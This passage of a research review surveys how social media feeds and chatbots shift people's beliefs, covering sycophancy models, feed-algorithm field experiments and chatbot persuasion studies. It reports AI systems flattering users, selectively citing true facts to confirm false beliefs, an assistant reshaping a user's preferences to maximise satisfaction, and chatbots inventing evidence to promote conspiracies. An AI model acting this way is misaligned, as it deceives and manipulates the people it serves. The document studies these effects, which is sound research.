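The harder problem is deciding which Bob should do the scoring. If it is Bob as he was at the start, the system will act on his wish to avoid conspiracy theories. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using it, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to give up those beliefs. Scoring by initial preferences can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one, and the system pushes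 him into it. If Bob as he is at the end does the scoring, any method that leaves him content is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots comes close to this, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

A much more cautious rule would allow the system to act only if every version of Bob would be at least as happy with the result as if it had done nothing. Under this rule, the system would do nothing for Bob. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and each one either permits influence that most people would object to or rules out nearly everything useful. Even "doing nothing" is hard to define, because Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, and it is not clear what that means for someone who has had a feed since he was twelve.

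Bob's scores are invented, so the example proves that such incentives can exist but gives no evidence that any real feed has acted on them. The model also assumes that the designer knows exactly what people want and how those wants will change. No company knows this, but the assumption strengthens the negative result, because even perfect knowledge would not settle whose preferences should count.

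### How a sycophantic chatbot can mislead a careful reasoner

A chatbot can also shift beliefs without planning ahead. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) model a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly. With each piece of evidence, she multiplies her odds on a claim by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

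The question has two possible answers, H = 1 and H = 0, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". The true answer is H = 1, and the user starts out undecided at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, H*, chosen at random in line with her current confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects k facts, with k set to 2. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
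3. The chatbot makes one claim, written ρ. With probability π it makes whichever claim best supports what she has just said, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of its facts at random and reports it honestly.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that π is zero, so every claim changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). Once she has heard twelve more claims for the false answer than for the true one, she is over 99% sure of the false answer, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and clearly more common even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, they happened in half of all conversations, because the claims carried no information and the user was equally likely to end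 up convinced of either answer.

In this model, the user's opinion determines which claim the chatbot presents, and hearing that claim makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again. This happens even though the chatbot never aims to convince her of anything. A chatbot that made up claims at random did less damage because its errors didn't depend on her opinions.

Preventing the chatbot from lying only partly helps, because it can still choose which true fact to mention, as in the one-sided answer about electric cars. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two facts will point the wrong way (1 − 0.6²). So when the user has just voiced the false belief, a fully sycophantic chatbot can truthfully support it 64% of the time, while an impartial one would do so 40% of the time, and this difference is enough to tilt the evidence in those rounds against the truth.

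Warning the user also helps. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts by treating every level of sycophancy, π, as equally likely, and works out the real level as she goes. She spirals much less often, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery becomes obvious and she stops listening. She is easier to fool when the chatbot sticks to facts than when it makes things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot.

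"Ideal" means something different for each of these users. The naive one reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source, so her bad results aren't very surprising. The informed one understands how the chatbot behaves, and probability theory limits how often she can go wrong. If she starts from even odds, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer can't exceed one in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is fair, but the frequent spirals in their results happen to trusting users, so the risk to real people depends a lot on how trusting they are. The simulated user also has no friends, newspapers or search engine to consult.

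*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which it tests on 557 people. In the model, a user shares a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples that fit it. The user mistakes these for independent evidence and becomes more confident, but on average gets no closer to the truth. In the experiment, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had three rounds to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the chatbot showed random examples that fitted the rule. Participants did not do significantly better with a chatbot instructed to contradict their guesses than with one instructed to confirm them (14.1% against 8.4%), so the results only partly support the model.

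Real conversations show some sign of the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs from people with delusional beliefs and found that a model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues would expect this result, but a better fit doesn't prove that the chatbot caused anyone's delusion.

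*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that people discount flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and adjust for it, while still learning from what the chatbot says. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, this effect shrank but did not reverse. However, the study tested single decisions on set tasks, while a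 delusional spiral develops over many exchanges on a subject the user keeps returning to.

### Whether badly served users would leave

Many economists would object that a company can't serve people badly for long, because users who get little from a service will leave it. On this view, a sensible company will aim for long-term satisfaction instead of clicks. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models part of this argument mathematically. In the model, a user returns more often when the value she gets from recommendations is above a certain threshold, and less often when it is below. If it stays below, she eventually stops visiting. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also support the objection, since participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

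The objection is strongest when people can tell that a service is bad for them and have a better alternative. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user leaves only when her net benefit falls below zero, so the threat of leaving guarantees only that the feed is no worse than her alternatives. Her net benefit from Feed B is well above zero. She would leave only if a rival offered Feed A and she noticed that she gained more from two items there than from ten on Feed B.

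The company also has to be able to see what keeps people using its service. This is difficult because return visits are sparse, come late, and can only partly be traced to any particular recommendation (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports that a job-matching platform had been maximising the number of matches, but found that users with too few matches tended to leave. The platform changed its rankings to help those users, and fewer people left, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. Even a company that succeeded in maximising return visits would not necessarily be benefiting its users, because people can return to a service for other reasons.

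One such reason is that everyone else is there. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 US college students made choices about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, knowing that some of these choices could take effect. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give it up alone, but would have paid $24 to have all participants at their university, themselves included, give it up together. Many were staying because they were afraid of missing out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the academic version of the work, reports that the students gain from the platforms by the standard economic measure but lose once the harm to non-users is included. College students may be unusually sensitive to what their friends are doing, but at least for them, staying on a platform was poor evidence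 that they benefited from it.

Honesty may not be a company's best way to keep its users, even if they leave bad services. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company whose users abandon its chatbot once they are convinced that it is less reliable than advertised. Agreeing with users earns the company nothing directly. They prove that if the chatbot is less reliable than advertised on some topic, answering truthfully is never the company's best policy. Well-informed sources tend to give bolder answers, so if users check every answer equally often, the company does best by having the chatbot exaggerate. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, it does better by moving some answers towards what they already believe, because users are less likely to check those. The result assumes the company cares only about looking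 reliable, so a company with other reasons to be honest could behave differently.

Aiming for long-term satisfaction also fails when the system can change what satisfies people. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to her plan. She goes back to fast food, stops worrying and is truly satisfied. She has no reason to leave, and a company that surveyed her a year later would find her satisfied.

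## Field experiments on social media feeds

To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers can run a field experiment. They randomly assign people to different versions of a service they already use, let them go about their lives, and compare the groups afterwards. Because only chance decided who got which version, a difference too large to be luck must come from the feed. This method can detect even changes that people wouldn't notice or mind, such as coming to love boat videos.

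### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological feed, "Following", which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

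About three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the study was in effect two experiments. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
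|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, could be chance |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | Up 4.7 percentage points | No clear change |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Up 5.5 points | No clear change |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | Down 7.4 points | No clear change |
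| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No clear change | No clear change |
| Wellbeing | No clear change | No clear change |

Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. The algorithm changed opinions on the issues of the day but not party loyalties. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current news. Switching it off didn't move people back, and a small sample can't explain that, because this part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to compare the parties reliably.

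The algorithm's political tilt was fairly modest. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed (32.0% and 33.0%). The mix of sources changed much more. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% on the chronological feed to 11.3% on the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

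People who switched the algorithm on also started following some of the activists. They became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, with no matching change for liberal ones. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, because people were already following the accounts that had influenced them. However, the comparison of feeds covers only 599 people.

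If this explanation is right, it complicates the usual advice to take back control by choosing the chronological feed. A user who turns off the algorithmic feed after several years keeps a list of followed accounts that the algorithm helped shape. The user chose to follow each account, but the algorithm had determined which strangers they came across.

The two halves of the experiment also involved different sorts of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a degree and to use X for serious news. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they accept that they couldn't measure every difference. For example, people who want more control over what they see might both avoid the algorithm and react to it differently.

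These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a feed only reflects opinions its users already have, but they don't settle whether the feed manipulated anyone. Someone who reads more posts about immigration and then ranks it as more important may have learned something, or may have mistaken the most prominent subject for the most important one. The survey answers would look the same in either case.

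### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

For several years the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political opinions. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments involving consenting users. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) says that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

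In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users to a chronological feed for three months. According to the center's summary, these users spent roughly a fifth less time on the platforms than those who kept the algorithmic feed. On Facebook they saw 43% fewer uncivil posts but 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, though such content was only a small part of the feed. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect from removing political adverts for six weeks.

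These results conflict with the X experiment much less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who were used to it, and when Gauthier and colleagues did that on X, they found no political effect either. Neither team found any change in affective polarisation. The effects on X appeared when people switched the algorithm on, which the 2020 experiments did not test. Those effects were on opinions about current events, which probably shift more easily than feelings about a party. X in 2023 also had more political content than Facebook in 2020, and a different owner.

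Facebook users may also have built up lasting lists of sources under the algorithm's influence, but this is a guess, since Gauthier and colleagues measured it only on X. Experiments that take people off a platform offer some indirect support. If followed accounts keep an algorithm's influence going, cutting people off from those accounts should have an effect that changing the order of posts does not. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation, and that leaving it before the 2020 election may have reduced support for Trump, although that result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

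Another problem with the 2020 experiments came to light later. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the time of the election, some of them during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an unusually strict version of the algorithm. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. This drop could explain much of the algorithm's apparent advantage in filtering out such sources. The changes matter less for the results on attitudes, but they mean that nobody tested Facebook's everyday algorithm for the full three months.

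Users with the chronological feed shifted some of their time to TikTok and YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press's primer on the studies. An experiment like this one therefore partly compares a company's algorithm with its competitors'.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Comparing a chronological feed with an algorithmic one can't show which kind of post causes which effect, because the feeds differ in many ways at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed before it appeared on the screen and passed it to a language model, which scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition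 to working across party lines. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, whose feeds were unchanged for the first three days. The researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treatment group and inserted extra ones for another. Each had its own comparison group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, a comparison that mostly reflects how slow the rise has been.

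In short surveys placed in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, while those who saw extra ones reported more. These differences had disappeared by the end of the study. The number of visits, the time spent on X and the rates of liking and sharing did not change significantly.

When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed anything, and others guessed at changes that Piccardi and colleagues had not made. Of the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing the worry that a feed can change how people feel without their knowing, and it shows that a feed can do so for small effects over a week. Ordinary users are probably no better at spotting such changes, since these participants knew they were in a study and had installed the software themselves.

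Gauthier and colleagues found that switching feeds on the same platform had no effect on affective polarisation, perhaps because switching changes the number of hostile posts far less than a tool built to remove them does. Piccardi and colleagues used such a tool and cut hostile posts by 91%. They also selected people whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics, so the effect they found would probably be smaller for someone who mostly follows football.

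### Asking people whether they wanted the posts

An algorithm that shows people angry posts may just be giving them what they like. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 Twitter (now X) users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

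The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading these tweets. Overall, readers still rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm kept people on the site for longer, so at least for politics, the tweets that held people's attention were not the ones they said they wanted.

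Milli and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, ranking posts by what people say they want, with a feed of the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own party but about as many on the opposing party. Ranking posts this way may make people calmer and more insulated from opposing views. The pool of tweets was small, however, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side.

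This study shows what the algorithm selected on one occasion and how people reacted to each tweet as they read it, but not whether those reactions lasted.

### Six months with a different algorithm

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the longest test of alternative rankings so far. They invited other researchers to design better feeds, then tested three of the entries and two designs of their own. One design moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and also moved down posts with insults or outrage. A third added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum, a fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and a fifth showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. None of them let participants set the ranking themselves,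 which is a separate line of research.

Like Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, this study used a browser extension, but it covered Facebook, X and Reddit together. It followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five designs, affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Less divisive ranking reduced time spent by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X.

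The effect on polarisation is very small, and only three of the ten main outcomes that Stray and colleagues tested changed at all. But the effect agrees with what Piccardi and colleagues found, and it was in the same direction for all five designs. Stray and colleagues also think they underestimated what a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on computers and most people read social media on their phones.

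Participants' wellbeing didn't improve, and they didn't know more about the news, even when the design added news to their feeds. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations, mostly because of the designs that added news or challenged stereotypes. The design that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experience, so the decline may be avoidable.

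Reducing polarisation is also a form of steering. The participants had agreed to take part, but they didn't know which ranking they had, and a committed partisan might not want to feel cooler towards her own party, even if that would be better for society. By the definition used here, the new feeds empowered her only if the change served her own values. Stray and colleagues didn't set out to measure whether it did, and they acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical questions.

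### How much use people would choose in advance

Other experiments have tried to measure how much people value having a feed at all. For *Digital addiction* (2026), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and put an app on their phones that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, which suggests that the habit had weakened. Others got a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep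 the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they expected to be tempted to exceed their limits.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no trouble with self-control. This excess was under ten minutes a day for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), also reports that people seemed to be only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits build up. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that users predict the downsides of a visit fairly well, so it may predict that people will leave sooner than they do.

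However, this experiment did not change anyone's ranking algorithm. The 31% is how far people exceeded their own plans, and the results don't show how much of that excess comes from the design of feeds and how much from the ordinary appeal of friends, gossip and videos. The figure also includes web browsing, and it might be higher today because short videos have become far more common since 2020.

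People can overuse social media and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American social media users. Estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which content that leaves people wanting more reduces the benefit of a visit long before it eliminates it.

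Experiments in which people give up Facebook suggest that it helps them follow public affairs but makes them very slightly less happy. A four-week break from Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations in an earlier experiment by Allcott and others, and a later study of Facebook and Instagram found a gain of about 0.05. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports the effects in its title from an experiment that paused people's accounts during France's 2022 presidential election. It puts the average gain in wellbeing from leaving, across several such studies, at 0.05 standard deviations. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) found that Americans who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election took less part in politics.

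### Choosing alone and choosing together

Researchers usually estimate a platform's value to its users by asking what payment they would demand to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that this is the wrong question when being left out is unpleasant.

The two averages from their experiment with students can both be measured against the present situation, in which everyone is on TikTok. For the average user, leaving alone for four weeks is worth −$55, and leaving along with everyone else is worth +$24. Being off TikTok is therefore worth $79 more when classmates are off it too. Students who stay avoid the loss from leaving alone, but they can't by themselves get everyone to leave, which the average user would prefer.

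Students still got some value from TikTok itself. Brookings (2026) reports that the payment they wanted for giving it up fell only to $39 when fewer others on campus used it. It also reports that the average amount students would have paid to switch TikTok off for everyone rose to $43 when the researchers included non-users. The same person can enjoy the videos, want payment to give them up and still wish that nobody had them.

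The fact that people choose to use a platform is therefore a weaker defence of it than it sounds. The choice shows that a student would rather be on TikTok than be the only one missing. Bursztyn drew the same conclusion in an interview for Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023), adding that it doesn't mean the students enjoy social media itself. Allcott and colleagues' results weaken the defence in a different way, since a person who opens an app tonight may be going against what she decided this morning. She can tackle that problem alone with a time limit, but no setting on her own phone can get her classmates off TikTok.

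57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram, but only 4% of people who used digital maps said this about maps, which suggests that users weren't simply following a fashion for complaining about technology. The students' choices also involved real money. However, the averages make the feeling look stronger than it usually was. According to *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary of the research, the median TikTok user would have paid only about $10 for everyone to leave, and the average for Instagram was only $6. Since the trap depends on who else is on the platform, changing the algorithm would not necessarily free anyone.

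### Effects that individual experiments miss

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's the same. If a platform demoted outrage for all its users, people who post for a living would have less reason to write outraged posts, and everyone's feed would change again. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate some of these wider effects by simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They fitted a model to several years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. The users' attention spread across more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more. An experiment that surveys individuals about their attitudes would miss this kind of change. But the simulation keeps the politicians' and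 outlets' posts fixed, so it leaves out how they would respond to the new feed.

The experiments are also short compared with how long people use these services. The longest lasted six months, while someone who joined Facebook at 15 may have used it for half her life. Most participants were American adults, often studied around an election, although much of the public worry is about teenagers. The results describe Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 or 2024, and the algorithms have changed since then. A company can change its ranking at any time without telling researchers, as Meta did during the 2020 experiment.

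These experiments are hard to repeat on today's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues could use a setting that X offered to everyone, but most other designs need either help from the company or a browser extension, which takes money and technical skill to build. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that companies are increasingly restricting collaboration and access to their data, and examines simulated users as a substitute.

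## Experiments on chatbots that change people's beliefs

A feed influences people mostly by choosing among other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes its own arguments and answers objections. Researchers can also set a chatbot's aim with a single instruction. In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, people rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with people who had no such conversation, or whose chatbot argued for the opposite side. This comparison shows how much the conversation changed people's ratings, but not whether the ratings changed because people learned something.

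### How far conversation moves political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants ended up about 9 points closer to the chatbot's position, and those who had initially opposed it moved about 15 points. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to it remained.

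Opinions of presidential candidates seem harder to shift. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* gives 2.3. In similar experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The US effects were smaller perhaps because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years before.

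*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the American experiment lasted a month. Participants in all three countries knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

These shifts aren't necessarily manipulation just because they are large, or education just because they came from arguments. Chance decided which candidate each chatbot supported, so the same undecided voter could have moved towards Harris or Trump, and at most one of those moves can have brought her closer to the better choice for her. But a juror who has heard only the prosecution will also lean towards a conviction without having been manipulated. This is a problem only if she never hears the defence. Voters in these experiments heard only one side, whereas Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns are full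 of competing messages.

### What makes the chatbots persuasive

The evidence so far mostly suggests that personalising a chatbot's arguments makes them little more persuasive, although many people worry that a chatbot will learn enough about someone to find an argument that person can't resist. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their chatbots information about the participant, such as earlier opinions, age and party, which increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Interactive messages weren't either, which conflicts with Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger comparison. However, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, cite an experiment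 by Matz and colleagues in which messages written to suit a person's psychological profile did persuade better. They suggest that researchers may mean different things by personalisation.

Chatbots persuade best when they supply a lot of facts, or things that look like facts. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned their chatbots one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most persuasive was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

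Speed helps chatbots persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The chatbots moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second. When the researchers held a chatbot to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned after about eight hours of extra coaching. In a separate test with real money, chatbots were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children, which suggests that they can change what people do as well as the opinions they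 report.

In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals judged 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. The average chatbot made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22.1, of which about 30% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

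David Rand, an author of both the British and the election experiments, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing false ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

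A chatbot can become more persuasive and less accurate without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after pre-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but a company could easily produce a shift like this while tuning a chatbot for something else.

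### Talking people out of conspiracy theories and into them

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people became less convinced of a conspiracy theory after discussing it with a chatbot that argued against it. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

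People do not seem to change their minds because they think a computer must be right. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further for theories about health, concluding that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are talking to an AI.

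If the arguments do the work, bad arguments might do it too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that he or she was unsure about, and chance decided whether the chatbot argued against it or for it. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and belief changed as follows on a 100-point scale:

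| Chatbot | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 |

When chatbots were not told to be accurate, they were on average no more persuasive arguing for the truth than for falsehoods. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation full of invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. The researchers then revealed the deception and had a chatbot rebut the false claims, after which the participant's certainty fell to 10%.

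In the first two experiments, participants also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the truthful chatbot's, and said it gave them more information they hadn't heard before. Because people can feel informed by a chatbot that has misled them, studies in which people say a chatbot taught them something are hard to interpret. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), for example, users of a chatbot that gave voting advice generally agreed that they now understood the political landscape better, which may well be true but is hard to confirm from their answers alone.

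Costello and colleagues did find some advantages for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections left people who had heard the case for a theory less convinced of it than when they arrived, although the corrections came immediately and few people outside a laboratory get one. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it had little effect, so people seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe.

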